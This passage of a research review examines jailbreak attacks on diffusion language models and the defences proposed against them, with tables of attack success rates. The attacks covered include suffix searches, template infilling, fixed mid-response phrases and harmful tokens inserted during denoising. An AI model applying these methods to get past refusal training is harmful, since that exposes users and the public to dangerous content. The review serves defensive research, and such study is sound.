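| MMaDA, without safety training | 79.7% | 85.3% | 92.7% |

On LLaDA, the second search succeeded nearly three times as often as the first and took about 12 minutes per request instead of more than four hours. The model and the attacker's access were the same, so the first search's low success rate was largely due to the search itself. Bach and colleagues also warn that attacks built for autoregressive models don't transfer to diffusion models without new work. The 16% that He and colleagues measured on LLaDA-1.5 may therefore reflect the limits of their attack more than the model's resistance, although the two studies used different decoding settings and judges.

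Yamabe and Sakuma use a theorem to justify relying on the first prediction. They assume that as the model fills in parts of the target, the target never becomes less likely than it was in the first prediction. Under this assumption, the log-probability of the finished response is at least the log-probability in the first prediction divided by the number of steps.

The division can't be right as printed. If a response consists of two tokens, each an independent coin flip, and is written in two steps, its probability is 1/4, but the theorem would require at least 1/2. The statement holds in this example without the division. A constant factor doesn't affect which suffix scores best, so the error doesn't undermine the measured success rates.

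The results are also relevant to the claim that left-to-right order confines an attacker to the start of a response. In the decoding process that Yamabe and Sakuma describe, the software chooses at random which positions to fill, so it is as likely to fill a position in the middle first as one at the start. Optimised prompts still made LLaDA respond harmfully to more than half of the requests, which is evidence that a prompt can control the meaning of a whole response. The study doesn't measure whether the target wording appeared at any particular position, so it doesn't show exact control over the middle. It also doesn't compare random order with other orders.

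These rates use a fairly lenient standard. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 5, and Yamabe and Sakuma counted any score of 3 or more as a success, including responses that engaged with the request without being plainly inappropriate. A specialised safety classifier gave lower rates for the stronger search, 43% on LLaDA and 36% on LLaDA-1.5, compared with 1% or less for plain requests.

### Attacks that need no access to the weights

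Yamabe and Sakuma also tested three attacks in which another language model writes and revises the prompts. The attacker needs only the target model's responses, so these attacks could also work against a hosted model.

For PAIR, one of the three attacks, the success rate depended heavily on the judge. On LLaDA, it succeeded on 44% of requests according to GPT-4o but only 5% according to the safety classifier. Yamabe and Sakuma found that revising a prompt sometimes made the request milder, so the model answered without giving real help. He et al. reported a success rate of 18% for PAIR on the same model and set of requests. The other two attacks succeeded on 81% and 93% of requests according to GPT-4o, and on 68% and 77% according to the classifier, so a lenient judge alone doesn't explain their high rates.

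Even when the attacker sends a plain request, a longer response length can make a harmful answer more likely. Mo and colleagues found that the rate of harmful responses rose from about 1% with 128 or 256 tokens to about 14% with 1,024. Yamabe and Sakuma, who saw a similar rise at 512 tokens, suggest that the model may treat many blanks as a request for a long answer, whereas refusals are usually short. An attacker who controls only the prompt can use this only if the service lets them choose the number of blanks.

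## What happens when text is fixed in the middle before generation starts?

An attacker who can fix text inside the response no longer has to work against the order in which a diffusion model writes. The fixed tokens are in place before the first denoising step, so they affect the model's first prediction for every blank, including the blanks that come before them. If s is the fixed text, the first prediction for a blank yᵢ is

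P(yᵢ | x, s)

instead of P(yᵢ | x). Standard decoding also leaves s in place, as Yamabe and Sakuma note, although a model that can revise committed tokens, such as LLaDA2.1, might replace the attacker's text unless the software protects it.

Fixing text this way also has ordinary uses. *Unlocking the Potential of Diffusion Language Models through Template Infilling* (2025) places fixed phrases throughout a response to structure answers to coding and mathematics problems. In some of its examples, the phrases lead the model to criticise a harmful request and answer safely.

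The experiments below used LLaDA, Dream and similar models, which can read the whole response at every step. A block diffusion model fills each block without access to later ones, so a phrase fixed in a later block should not affect earlier blocks.

### Why a fixed phrase can displace a refusal

After refusal training, the toy model from the first section refuses (opening C) with probability 0.98. The attacker's phrase appears with probability 0.007, of which opening A contributes 0.006. If the attacker fixes the phrase, an ideal model chooses A with probability 0.006 / 0.007, or about 0.86, and B otherwise, so it never refuses, even though the training has not changed.

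Real refusals don't rule out later text so strictly. If the phrase followed a refusal once in 1,000 responses, an ideal model would still refuse with probability 0.12. If it followed a refusal once in ten, the probability would be 0.93. A fixed phrase therefore displaces a refusal only if it is much more common after compliance than after refusal.

Yamabe and Sakuma fixed a single word or short expression halfway through LLaDA's response to one harmful request, then measured the total probability of nine refusal expressions. Words that continue a series of steps lowered this probability most. Words for weapons and other dangerous things had no consistent effect, probably because refusals often mention what was requested. Some unrelated words also lowered the probability, perhaps because they rarely occur in refusals. Because the experiment used only one request, it provides little evidence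 of how individual words would rank on others.

Bach and colleagues point out that one inserted token shifts the predictions for all remaining blanks at once. They measured the effect with their ratio of refusal words to compliance words, which is normally higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. When the attacker supplied a template of fixed passages separated by blanks, the harmful request had the higher ratio in 23% of comparisons for LLaDA, down from 86%, and in 15% for Dream, down from 90%.

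A figure below 50% means that harmful requests now look less likely to be refused than harmless ones. However, the ratio may partly reflect the format of the response, because the list of compliance words includes some that introduce steps, and a structured template makes such words more likely anyway.

### Which positions matter most?

Two studies of LLaDA-8B-Instruct reached opposite conclusions. Xie and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, fixing a phrase at token 1, 40, 80, 120 or 160 of the response. GPT-4.1 scored the harm from 1 to 5, and a score above 3 counted as a success. The attack worked better the later the phrase appeared. The model often agreed briefly and then refused when the phrase was at the start, but when the phrase was in the middle, it sometimes refused first and then returned to the harmful request, which kept the response consistent with the phrase.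 Xie and colleagues conclude that the middle of a response matters more for safety than its start.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, found that a fixed phrase had the most effect at the start of a response. They generated 128-token responses to the 313 requests in StrongREJECT and used the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 to judge whether each response was harmful. They fixed the same agreeing phrase at five positions in the responses of chat models, and a refusing phrase at the same positions in the responses of base models. The table shows the share of harmful responses.

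| Position of the phrase | LLaDA chat model, agreeing phrase | Dream chat model, agreeing phrase | LLaDA base model, refusing phrase | Dream base model, refusing phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 1.29% | 1.92% | 86.26% | 66.45% |
| Start | 93.93% | 74.12% | 7.67% | 10.86% |
| One eighth through | 71.88% | 31.63% | 16.61% | 24.60% |
| One quarter through | 51.12% | 20.45% | 35.14% | 35.78% |
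| Halfway through | 38.34% | 5.11% | 35.46% | 48.56% |
| Three quarters through | 29.71% | 5.11% | 41.85% | 60.38% |

Both phrases were less effective when placed closer to the end of the response. On LLaDA, the agreeing phrase made harmful responses over twenty times as common even in its latest position. On Dream, a phrase in the second half gave the attacker little control, producing 16 harmful responses compared with 6 without it.

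The two studies used different judges and request sets, but each study used the same ones at every position. These differences can therefore explain why one study found higher rates more easily than why the trends run in opposite directions.

The wording is a more likely cause. Xie and colleagues used general phrases of agreement at the first token and phrases that introduce a further step everywhere else. Yamabe and Sakuma's experiment suggests that words that continue a series prevent refusals better than words of agreement do. If so, the success rate would rise between tokens 1 and 40 even if position had no effect. Wang and colleagues used a phrase that both agrees and announces a list of steps, which may be why it worked so well at the start.

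This doesn't explain a further rise between tokens 40 and 160, where Xie and colleagues drew phrases from a single set. Response length may contribute to that rise. A phrase that introduces a further step implies earlier steps, and a later position leaves more room for them. A phrase that announces a list needs room after it, and a 128-token response has only about 32 tokens left at the three-quarter mark, including the phrase itself. Xie and colleagues don't report their response length, so this explanation is a guess.

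Wang and colleagues provide the better evidence on position because they kept the wording the same. Their result supports the view that a fixed phrase is most powerful near the start of a short response, but it doesn't show that this holds for long responses or other phrases. To settle the question, researchers would need to test every phrase at every position, adjusting the response length to keep the number of blanks after the phrase constant.

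The two studies agree that a phrase fixed in the middle can lead the model to produce harmful text even when the response opens with a refusal. In one example from Wang and colleagues, LLaDA refuses in its first sentence but gives harmful steps after the fixed phrase, so a filter that checks only the opening would miss them.

### Position and denoising step

Wang and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a token's position from the effect of the step at which the decoder commits it. When LLaDA and Dream refused harmful requests normally, the refusal words appeared mainly in the first 8% of steps and the first 2% to 8% of positions, so either the step or the position could have mattered.

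The position experiment held the timing constant, since every phrase was in place before the first step. Another experiment varied the timing, using 100 harmful requests, some with templates and some without. At one chosen step between 1 and 64, the software checked whether either of two refusal words was the model's top prediction for any blank. If so, it immediately filled the blank with that word, and the run then continued as usual.

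Committing a refusal word in the first few steps made base models less likely to give harmful responses, but the rate of harmful responses gradually returned to its original level after step 8. For chat models, the benefit disappeared at around steps 16 to 32. Wang and colleagues call this shallow-step alignment, meaning that safety depends heavily on what the decoder commits in its first few steps.

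Other things besides timing changed in this experiment. The software didn't intervene in a run if no blank had a refusal word as its top prediction, so intervening at later steps may have had less effect partly because fewer refusal words were left to commit. The position of the committed word could also vary.

Wang and colleagues also looked at what happens without any intervention. They tracked a list of refusal words in the first 16 positions.

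| Responses | Refusal word was a top prediction | Decoder committed a refusal word | Average length of the refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, unsafe | 98% | 4.1% | 7.4 steps |
| LLaDA, safe | 100% | 98% | 21.3 steps |
| Dream, unsafe | 96% | 2% | 4.9 steps |
| Dream, safe | 100% | 100% | 18.8 steps |

In almost every unsafe response, the model had at some point predicted a refusal word that the decoder then discarded. He and colleagues saw the opposite in LLaDA-1.5, where refusals replaced early fragments of agreement.

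The 98% probably overstates how close the model came to refusing. One matching top prediction at any of the 16 positions was enough to count, and LLaDA's list includes ordinary words such as "but" and "information". The difference in commitment rates is unsurprising, because a response with refusal words near its start is usually safe. The experiment that forced early commitment is better evidence that timing affects the outcome.

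### Does safety training reach later steps?

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, repeated Qi and colleagues' token-by-token comparison on diffusion models. They had LLaDA's base model answer 150 harmful requests from a public dataset. They then filled in each answer one token at a time and calculated the KL divergence between the aligned and base models' predictions for the next position to be filled. The calculation was the same as Qi and colleagues', except that the known text could be anywhere in the response.

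Jeung and colleagues tested filling the answers from left to right, in order of confidence, and at random. With all three orders, and in both LLaDA-8B-Instruct and LLaDA-1.5, the divergence was high in the first few steps and then fell quickly. The random order is the most informative because its first steps fill positions scattered across the whole response. If safety training affected only the opening positions, the divergence would not be concentrated in the early steps.

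This supports the idea of shallow-step alignment, but each step in this test also adds a token of a harmful answer. The aligned model may behave more like the base model because the response contains more harmful text, regardless of the step at which that text was added. As with autoregressive models, the divergence also includes changes in style.

Yamabe and Sakuma trace the weakness to training that always starts from a blank response, so the model never learns to recover from a partly harmful one. Qi and colleagues gave a similar explanation for autoregressive models.

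### Adding harmful tokens during generation

Yamabe and Sakuma also measured how many harmful tokens it takes to change the outcome. They assumed an attacker who controls the decoding software and already has a harmful answer from another model. At a chosen step, the software replaces the model's predictions with this answer, then turns most of the tokens back into blanks, as usual. The model then completes the response.

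The responses had 128 tokens and the decoder committed one per step, so an intervention at step 16 left 16 tokens of the harmful answer in place, at random positions. The table shows the success rates for LLaDA-8B-Instruct on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, averaged over three runs.

| Step of the intervention | Harmful-answer tokens in place | Success according to GPT-4o | Success according to Llama Guard 3 |
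|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 17.3% | 15.0% |
| 4 | 4 | 44.0% | 37.0% |
| 8 | 8 | 68.7% | 56.3% |
| 16 | 16 | 88.7% | 80.7% |
| 32 | 32 | 96.7% | 92.0% |

A single token from a harmful answer changed the result for about one request in seven. Elsewhere in the paper, Yamabe and Sakuma give 21% for this case, which is within the variation between runs. LLaDA-1.5 gave similar results, with rates of 14.7% for one token and 87.3% for 16. Yamabe and Sakuma also measured the probability of refusal expressions directly and found it was close to zero with four tokens in place, even though many of those tokens were probably unimportant words.

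The table mainly shows the effect of the amount of fixed text. It provides little evidence about timing, so it is weak evidence against the finding that early steps matter most. Yamabe and Sakuma's attack grows stronger at later steps, but their later interventions also insert more text, whereas Wang and colleagues committed one refusal word at a time. The replacement also covers the whole response, so it removes any refusal the model has already committed. Intervening at step 16 is therefore much like fixing 16 scattered tokens before generation starts.

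### How often do templates succeed?

The most widely tested infilling attack, DIJA, uses another language model to turn a harmful request into a template of fixed text with blanks where the harmful details would go. Jeung and colleagues tested it on the first 160 requests in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, with responses of 512 tokens.

| Model | Standard prompts, no fixed text | Fixed opening | Template |
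|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 14.6% | 69.6% | 82.9% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 12.7% | 67.7% | 82.7% |
| Dream-7B | 0.2% | 64.0% | 84.4% |

Dream almost never answered the standard prompts, but it resisted templates no better than LLaDA did. These tests compare the same safety-trained model with and without infilling, which the studies of code completion could not do. They show that refusal training carries over poorly to templates.

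The order in which the model filled in the text made little difference. Jeung and colleagues ran the template attack with five decoding orders, including left to right, right to left and random. Its success rate stayed between 76.9% and 84.4% on LLaDA and between 80.6% and 87.5% on Dream. A model's tendency to fill in text from left to right evidently offers no protection once the attacker's text is in place.

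Other researchers report lower rates for the same attack. In *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates*, Gan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured about 60% on both LLaDA and Dream with HarmBench requests. Wang and colleagues report even lower rates. The next table compares results for LLaDA-8B-Instruct.

| Study | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeung and colleagues | 82.9% | 87.5% | 82.1% |
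| Yamabe and Sakuma, Llama Guard 3 | not reported | 83.0% | not reported |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 | 40.5% | 8.0% | 8.6% |

On JailbreakBench, two studies tested the same model with the same classifier and reported attack success rates of 83% and 8%. The researchers must have run the attack differently, because the classifier was the same and two people who checked the responses in the lower study, by Wang and colleagues, counted only 12% and 14% as harmful. Most of the safe responses to the template attack in that study began with a standard apology, which would be unlikely if a template already occupied the start of the response. Wang and colleagues may have put the template in the prompt and left the response blank. If so, their rates don't measure infilling in the sense used here.

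The higher rates may also overstate how much harmful content the model produced. A template can itself contain harmful text, and a judge that reads the whole response may count it. When Struppek and colleagues tested forced openings, they hid the attacker's text from the judges. Hiding the template's text in the same way would limit the measurement to what the model added. Jeung and colleagues also tested an extreme case in which the attacker writes nearly all of a harmful answer and leaves one sentence blank. An attacker who can write that much may need little from the model, although the missing sentence could be the most important one.

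An infilling attacker controls the exact wording of the fixed text. In the blanks, the template lets the attacker control only what kind of content appears and how many tokens it may take up. These tests don't show that the resulting details are correct.

### Who can fix text in the middle?

Anyone who runs an open-weight diffusion model can fix tokens at any position. Infilling mainly saves them effort, because they could also remove the model's refusals in other ways, such as training it further or editing its weights.

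Infilling would matter more on a hosted service, where the customer can't change the weights. Inception Labs offers a limited form of it through Mercury Edit 2, a model for editing code. According to the company's *Create a fill-in-the-middle completion*, customers can send the text before a gap and, optionally, the text after it, and the model fills the gap. Inception Labs describes it as a tool for autocomplete in a code editor.

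Mercury Edit 2 gives customers less control than the attackers in these studies had. Customers can fix the text on both sides of one gap, but they can't submit a template with several gaps in a single request. None of the studies tested Mercury Edit 2, so its resistance to harmful infilling requests is unknown.

A provider of a diffusion chat model could prevent this access by accepting only a prompt and creating the blank response itself. An attacker could still type a template into the prompt and ask the model to complete it, but the model would write its answer in a separate, blank response and could begin with a refusal. If the provider let customers place text among the blanks, those customers would have the same access as the attackers in the template tests.

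## Which defences protect the middle of a diffusion model's response?

Researchers have proposed four main defences for diffusion models. MOSA (Xie and colleagues) trains the model to write a refusal in the middle of a harmful response. A2D (Jeung and colleagues) trains it to end the response at any blank inside harmful text. Recovery Alignment (Yamabe and Sakuma) trains it to recover when harmful tokens are already in place. Refusal-Aware Early Commitment, or RAEC (Wang and colleagues), leaves the model unchanged and makes the decoder commit early to any signs of a refusal. The four defences target different attackers and depend on generation order to different degrees.

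| Defence | What the attacker can do | Role of generation order |
|---|---|---|
| MOSA | Write prompts | Relies on nearly left-to-right order to keep attackers out of the middle |
| A2D | Write prompts, or fix text anywhere in the response | Should work in any order, because training hides tokens at random |
| Recovery Alignment | Write prompts, or insert tokens during denoising | Should work in any order, because training leaves harmful tokens at random positions |
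| RAEC | Write prompts or templates, but not change the decoder | Acts only in the first eight steps, on the first eight positions |

### A refusal between tokens 20 and 60

MOSA uses reinforcement learning on 3,000 harmful requests. For each training step, the software picks one refusal and one harmful phrase from prepared lists. It slides each phrase through tokens 20 to 60 of the response and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives the phrase's tokens at each place. The highest total is the phrase's score. For a phrase s with m tokens,

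score(s) = max over k of [log P(s₁ at position k) + … + log P(sₘ at position k + m − 1)]

where k is the starting position. The reward is the refusal's score minus the harmful phrase's score. Suppose both phrases have four tokens. If the model gives each token of the refusal a probability of 0.5 at its best position, and each token of the harmful phrase 0.1, the scores are −2.8 and −9.2, so the reward is 6.4. If training moves these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.01, the reward rises to 18.0. In the actual training run, it levelled off at about 15 to 18.

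Only the best position counts towards the objective, so the model can place the refusal wherever it fits in the window. Every refusal on the list finishes with an end marker, which cuts the response short even if an attacker has steered its opening. A second term in the objective penalises the model for moving far from its original predictions.

Xie and colleagues tested MOSA, which trains a model to place refusals in the middle of its response, on LLaDA-8B-Instruct against eight prompt attacks. In one of them, TAP, another language model writes and revises the prompts. MOSA cut TAP's success rate on AdvBench from 79.1% to 4.5%, while the same training at the start of the response cut it only to 29.6%. Across all eight attacks, success rates were 4% to 14% with MOSA and 22% to 36% with training at the start.

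The defence was weaker against requests disguised by elaborate stories or metaphors. One such attack, Avatar, still succeeded on 14.3% of AdvBench requests and 14.7% of HarmBench requests. Another, Speakeasy, succeeded on 8.1% and 14.5%. Xie and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few disguised requests. Being able to refuse mid-response doesn't help if the model fails to identify the request as harmful.

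They also tried attacks that take the defence into account. TAP and two other attacks, redirected from the opening of the response to its middle, succeeded 3.8% to 5.1% of the time. A suffix search for a chosen phrase at token 30 succeeded less than 4% of the time, compared with 2% before the defence. These attackers know where the refusal should appear, but they make their task harder than necessary by trying to place their own content there. A better test would let the attacker search for any prompt that yields a complete harmful answer without the refusal.

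Training took 12 minutes on two GPUs and had little effect on the model's abilities. Its scores fell from 69.8 to 68.3 on school mathematics, from 66.4 to 65.9 on general knowledge, and from 32.8 to 30.4 on programming. None of these benchmarks measures how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous.

Xie and colleagues assume that an attacker can control only the prompt, so their results don't cover infilling. However, their own experiments with fixed phrases show how much damage infilling can do.

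### End markers in every blank

In ordinary diffusion training, the model learns to restore hidden tokens. When the text is a harmful response, A2D instead trains the model to put an end marker in every hidden position. If the library sentence from the first section were harmful, for example, the model would learn to put an end marker in place of each hidden token in that sentence.

| Stage | Text |
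|---|---|
| Training text | The library opens at nine on weekdays. |
| After hiding three tokens | The library □ at □ on □ . |
| What ordinary training teaches | The library **opens** at **nine** on **weekdays** . |
| What A2D teaches | The library **[end]** at **[end]** on **[end]** . |

The loss for a harmful response is

−Σ log P(end marker at position i | x, visible tokens)

where x is the request and the sum runs over the hidden positions. The share of hidden tokens varies from almost none to all of them. When it is high, the example resembles an early denoising step. When it is low, it resembles a template in which an attacker has fixed most of the text. The model also learns from safe responses, for which the targets are the original words, so that it doesn't end every response.

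Jeung and colleagues applied this training to LLaDA and Dream, using 30,000 examples. On HarmBench, the success rate of the template attack fell from 82.9% to 1.3% on LLaDA and from 84.4% to 0.0% on Dream. Training on more refusals left the rates at 79.6% and 85.4%, while preference training lowered them to 45.0% and 68.1%. The refusal training used harmful requests from the same dataset, so A2D's success seems to come from practising on harmful text with gaps in it.

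Decoding order made little difference to this result. Across five orders, the template attack succeeded on at most 1.3% of requests to LLaDA and none to Dream. The defence was weaker against PAIR, the prompt attack described earlier, and order mattered more. PAIR succeeded on 8.8% of requests to A2D-trained LLaDA when the model decoded from right to left and 22.5% when it decoded from left to right, the most ordinary order.

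In the test where the attacker supplies a harmful answer with only one sentence missing, A2D reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero on three models. On Dream, the rate was zero with A2D and above 60% with every other kind of training. A2D's end marker can fill any gap, whereas a written refusal would have to fit between two harmful sentences.

The choice of token also affects general knowledge scores. Jeung and colleagues tried a common word, a rare word and an unused symbol in place of the end marker. These blocked most attacks, but the model scored 55 to 61 on general knowledge, compared with 63 with the end marker. Learning to produce more end markers may do less harm because the model already produces them at the ends of ordinary responses.

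A2D-trained models refused no harmless XSTest questions. A harder test used the 70 longest prompts in OR-Bench, another collection of harmless requests that sound harmful. After A2D training, the number LLaDA answered fell from 39 to 33, while LLaDA-1.5 answered six more than before and Dream went from 10 to 9. With so few prompts, these changes could be chance, but they don't support the paper's conclusion that A2D causes no false rejections on long requests. Dream is a poor test because it answered so few of the prompts even before the training.

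The software can also use the probability of an end marker to detect requests it should refuse. If that probability exceeds 0.9 at the leftmost blank in the first step, the software can stop before writing anything. This made refusals about six times as fast, and the software wrongly refused 1.6% of harmless XSTest requests.

### Practising recovery from harmful tokens

Recovery Alignment adapts recovery training to diffusion models by scattering harmful tokens through the response instead of putting them at its start. For each example, the software takes a harmful answer to a request, keeps some of its tokens at random positions and blanks out the rest. The model fills in the blanks, and a separate reward model scores the finished response for safety and usefulness. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more likely. Nobody has to write a safe answer that fits around the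 harmful tokens, because the model looks for one by trial and error.

The number of harmful tokens grows during training. At training step s out of S, the software starts generation from denoising step

t = ⌊t_min + (s / S) × (t_max − t_min)⌋

With responses of 128 tokens and 128 denoising steps, step t leaves about t harmful tokens in place. If t increases gradually during training from a t_min of 0 to a t_max of 32, about 16 harmful tokens are in place halfway through. Yamabe and Sakuma found that this gradual increase worked better than choosing t at random or keeping it constant. When t_max was too large, the model learned to write meaningless text that the reward model gave high scores.

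They compared their method directly with MOSA. They also tested a version that used the same reward but always started from a blank response, which makes it ordinary safety training. The table gives attack success rates on LLaDA-8B-Instruct for the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, with GPT-4o judging whether each attack succeeded.

| Attack | No added defence | MOSA | Same reward, blank start | Recovery Alignment |
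|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 44.3% | 27.3% | 26.3% | 10.0% |
| Optimised suffix | 58.0% | 28.0% | 25.0% | 11.3% |
| Gradually escalating conversation | 81.3% | 66.3% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| Request nested in a larger scenario | 92.7% | 77.7% | 75.7% | 72.3% |
| Template | 92.0% | 86.7% | 82.3% | 35.7% |
| 16 harmful tokens inserted | 88.7% | 79.7% | 76.7% | 8.3% |
| 32 harmful tokens inserted | 96.7% | 94.7% | 92.3% | 50.7% |

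MOSA is a defence against prompts, so its weak results in the last three rows are unsurprising. But it also protected the model much less than Xie and colleagues reported against the first four attacks, which use only prompts. This may be because the judge, requests and attacks were different, or because researchers testing a rival method don't always find its best settings.

The results in the third column are a problem for the theory behind MOSA. On LLaDA, placing refusals in the middle worked about as well as ordinary safety training that didn't target any position. On LLaDA-1.5, MOSA did better against PAIR (25.0% compared with 38.7%) but not clearly better against optimised suffixes (26.3% compared with 27.7%). The comparison by Xie and colleagues shows that training refusals in the middle works better than training them at the opening, but not that a developer has to target a particular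 position at all.

Starting from partly harmful responses made the largest difference, including against attacks that insert nothing. Yamabe and Sakuma suggest that a harmful answer, whatever the prompt, always passes through states that contain some harmful tokens, which gives the model a second chance to detect the harm. The defence was still vulnerable to requests nested in a larger scenario, just as MOSA was to disguised requests.

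Half the attacks succeeded when 32 of the 128 tokens were already taken from a harmful answer. Yamabe and Sakuma consider it practically impossible to write a sensible safe response around that many harmful tokens. A2D avoids this difficulty because its model doesn't have to write anything sensible. This may be why A2D reduced the template attack's success rate on JailbreakBench so sharply, from 87.5% to 1.3%, but the two studies used different response lengths and judges, and neither tested the other's method.

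Recovery Alignment left LLaDA's average score on eleven benchmarks almost unchanged, at 52.6 compared with 52.2. LLaDA's score on HumanEval fell from 22.0% to 17.1%, which means it solved eight fewer programming problems.

### Committing a refusal before it fades

RAEC is based on the finding that unsafe responses often contain brief signs of refusal that the decoder discards. It needs no training. In each of the first eight steps, the software checks the blanks among the first eight positions. It adds up the probabilities of a list of refusal words, and separately those of ten words typical of compliance. For LLaDA, it commits the most likely refusal word at a position if all of the following hold for three steps in a row:

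- The refusal words have a total probability of at least 0.0059.
- Their total exceeds that of the compliance words by at least 0.001.
- At least one refusal word is among the ten most likely tokens.

These thresholds are low enough that a position would qualify if refusal words had a probability of 3% and compliance words 1%, even though other words would be far more likely. To limit the damage from mistakes, the software can commit at most two words per response this way.

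| Requests | LLaDA, ordinary decoding | LLaDA with RAEC | Dream, ordinary decoding | Dream with RAEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, plain | 28.75% | 23.25% | 10.00% | 5.25% |
| HarmBench, template attack | 40.50% | 34.00% | 26.50% | 12.75% |
| JailbreakBench, template attack | 8.00% | 6.00% | 5.00% | 3.00% |

On LLaDA, RAEC also lowered PAIR's success rate from 48% to 36%. RAEC uses predictions the model has already made, so it requires no extra runs. Accuracy on school mathematics and news classification fell by at most half a percentage point. Wang and colleagues did not use a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous, where a rule that favours refusal words would be most likely to cause mistaken refusals.

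The template results are hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues may have put the template in the prompt and left the response blank. If so, the results don't show whether RAEC would help against a template in the response itself. An attacker who fixes the first eight positions would also leave RAEC no blanks to act on.

One of the paper's own checks suggests that the smaller differences are unreliable. Wang and colleagues limited RAEC to the first two steps but still required a signal to last for three. Under the published procedure, that version can never commit a refusal word, so it should match ordinary decoding. Yet its attack success rate on JailbreakBench templates was 5%, compared with 8% for ordinary decoding and 6% for standard RAEC. Either the rate varies between runs by more than the measured benefit, or the software differs from the published procedure. The reduction on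 Dream's HarmBench templates is too large for such variation to explain easily.

### Reopening committed tokens

Other defences let the decoder take back text it has already committed. *DiffuGuard* adds randomness to early commitments, so the decoder doesn't always choose its most confident prediction. After finishing the first block, it checks whether the text looks unsafe. If so, it turns part of the block back into blanks and fills them again.

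*Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) combines this with steering, which shifts the model's internal activations towards those of safe responses. The shift grows as the partial response looks more harmful. A small classifier also checks the first block of 32 tokens. If it classifies the block as unsafe, the software blanks out the whole block and 80% of the prompt, then generates again with steering.

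On JailbreakBench, this lowered the template attack's success rate on LLaDA from 85.5% to 63.4%, while *DiffuGuard* lowered it to 76.5%. On Dream, it barely changed the rate (35.8% before and 36.0% after), and *DiffuGuard* raised it to 56.7%. The method took 19.5% more computation than undefended generation. In a separate test on Dream with a single judge, the attack succeeded less often when the check came a quarter of the way through generation (59.3%) than when it came at the end (76%).

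Much of the protection on LLaDA comes from hiding the request, and the attack's success rate was 82.0% without it. On Dream, raising the hidden share of the prompt from 60% to 100% cut the attack's success rate from 77.9% to 26.5%, while refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose only from 13.2% to 17.0%. But a low refusal rate doesn't show that harmless users whose prompts trigger the check get useful answers, because the model can't properly answer a question that is hidden from it.

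Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Strike Back*, try to intervene more selectively. Their method, SADDER, marks a position as risky if its activations are closer to the average for harmful responses than to the average for safe ones. At risky positions, it changes the model's prediction P to

P′ = P + w × (P − P_unsafe)

where P_unsafe comes from a collection of unsafe texts and w sets the strength. Tokens that are more common in the unsafe texts become less likely, and other positions keep their original predictions.

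Yusuf and colleagues compared several methods on Dream using templates for 100 HarmBench requests. The table gives success rates, as judged by HarmBench's classifier and by Llama Guard 3, and perplexity, which measures how hard the text is for another language model to predict. Very high perplexity usually means the text is garbled. The last two rows are versions of *DiffuGuard*.

| Method | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | Perplexity |
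|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.0% | 80.7% | 11.4 |
| SADDER | 77.7% | 81.7% | 12.2 |
| Earlier steering and re-masking method | 68.0% | 82.3% | 45.9 |
| Repair of the model's own tokens only | 69.3% | 81.3% | 46.6 |
| Repair that can also change the attacker's text | 33.3% | 84.0% | 537 |

The last method prevents more than half of the successful attacks when scored by the first judge, but none when scored by the second, Llama Guard. Judging by the perplexity, this is probably because the text is garbled, so it may no longer work as instructions but still contain enough harmful words for Llama Guard to flag it. SADDER keeps the text readable but barely reduces the attack's success by either measure.

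SADDER did better when Yusuf and colleagues had it correct every position in the early steps and only selected positions after that. Against an attack that fixes less text, this version lowered the success rate from 51.7% to 42.7%. It also cut refusals of harmless XSTest questions from 55.5% to 17.9%. However, the share of harmful answers to XSTest's unsafe questions rose from zero to 6.9%.

Uniform-state models can revise any token, which gives a defence more chances to correct harmful text. When Yusuf and colleagues asked one such model, UDLM, to continue 300 unsafe prompts, SADDER reduced the share of unsafe continuations from 68.5% to 45.9%. On Duo, another uniform-state model, correcting every position produced fewer unsafe continuations than SADDER did. Neither test involved an attacker who fixes text in place within the response.

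### Attackers who know the defence or run the decoder

Apart from the redirected attacks on MOSA, most of these evaluations use attacks designed before the defence existed. Some of these attacks still adapt to the defended model. PAIR revises its prompts in response to the model's answers, and a suffix search run on the defended model uses its new weights. Against A2D-trained LLaDA, PAIR succeeded on 12.3% of HarmBench requests. An attacker who knew that A2D uses end markers, or that RAEC monitors only eight positions, might do better than PAIR, which doesn't use this information.

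There are also few direct comparisons between defences. Besides the test of MOSA against Recovery Alignment, the main ones involve re-masking methods. Jeung and colleagues compared A2D only with general safety training methods, and Wang and colleagues compared RAEC mainly with ordinary decoding and simplified versions of itself.

Someone who runs an open-weight model can leave out RAEC, re-masking and steering, which are part of the decoding software. MOSA, A2D and Recovery Alignment are trained into the weights, but they may still fail. *Re-Mask and Redirect* (Singh, 2026) found that when the attacker could alter the denoising process, a model with A2D gave harmful responses to 89.9% of requests, compared with 76.1% for the undefended model. A2D's near-zero rates therefore apply to an attacker who fixes text and then lets the decoder run normally.

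Recovery Alignment trains the model on some interference with denoising, and the rows for inserted tokens in the comparison with MOSA show how well this works. It protected the model well against 16 inserted harmful tokens but much less well against 32, and an attacker who controls the decoder can insert 32.
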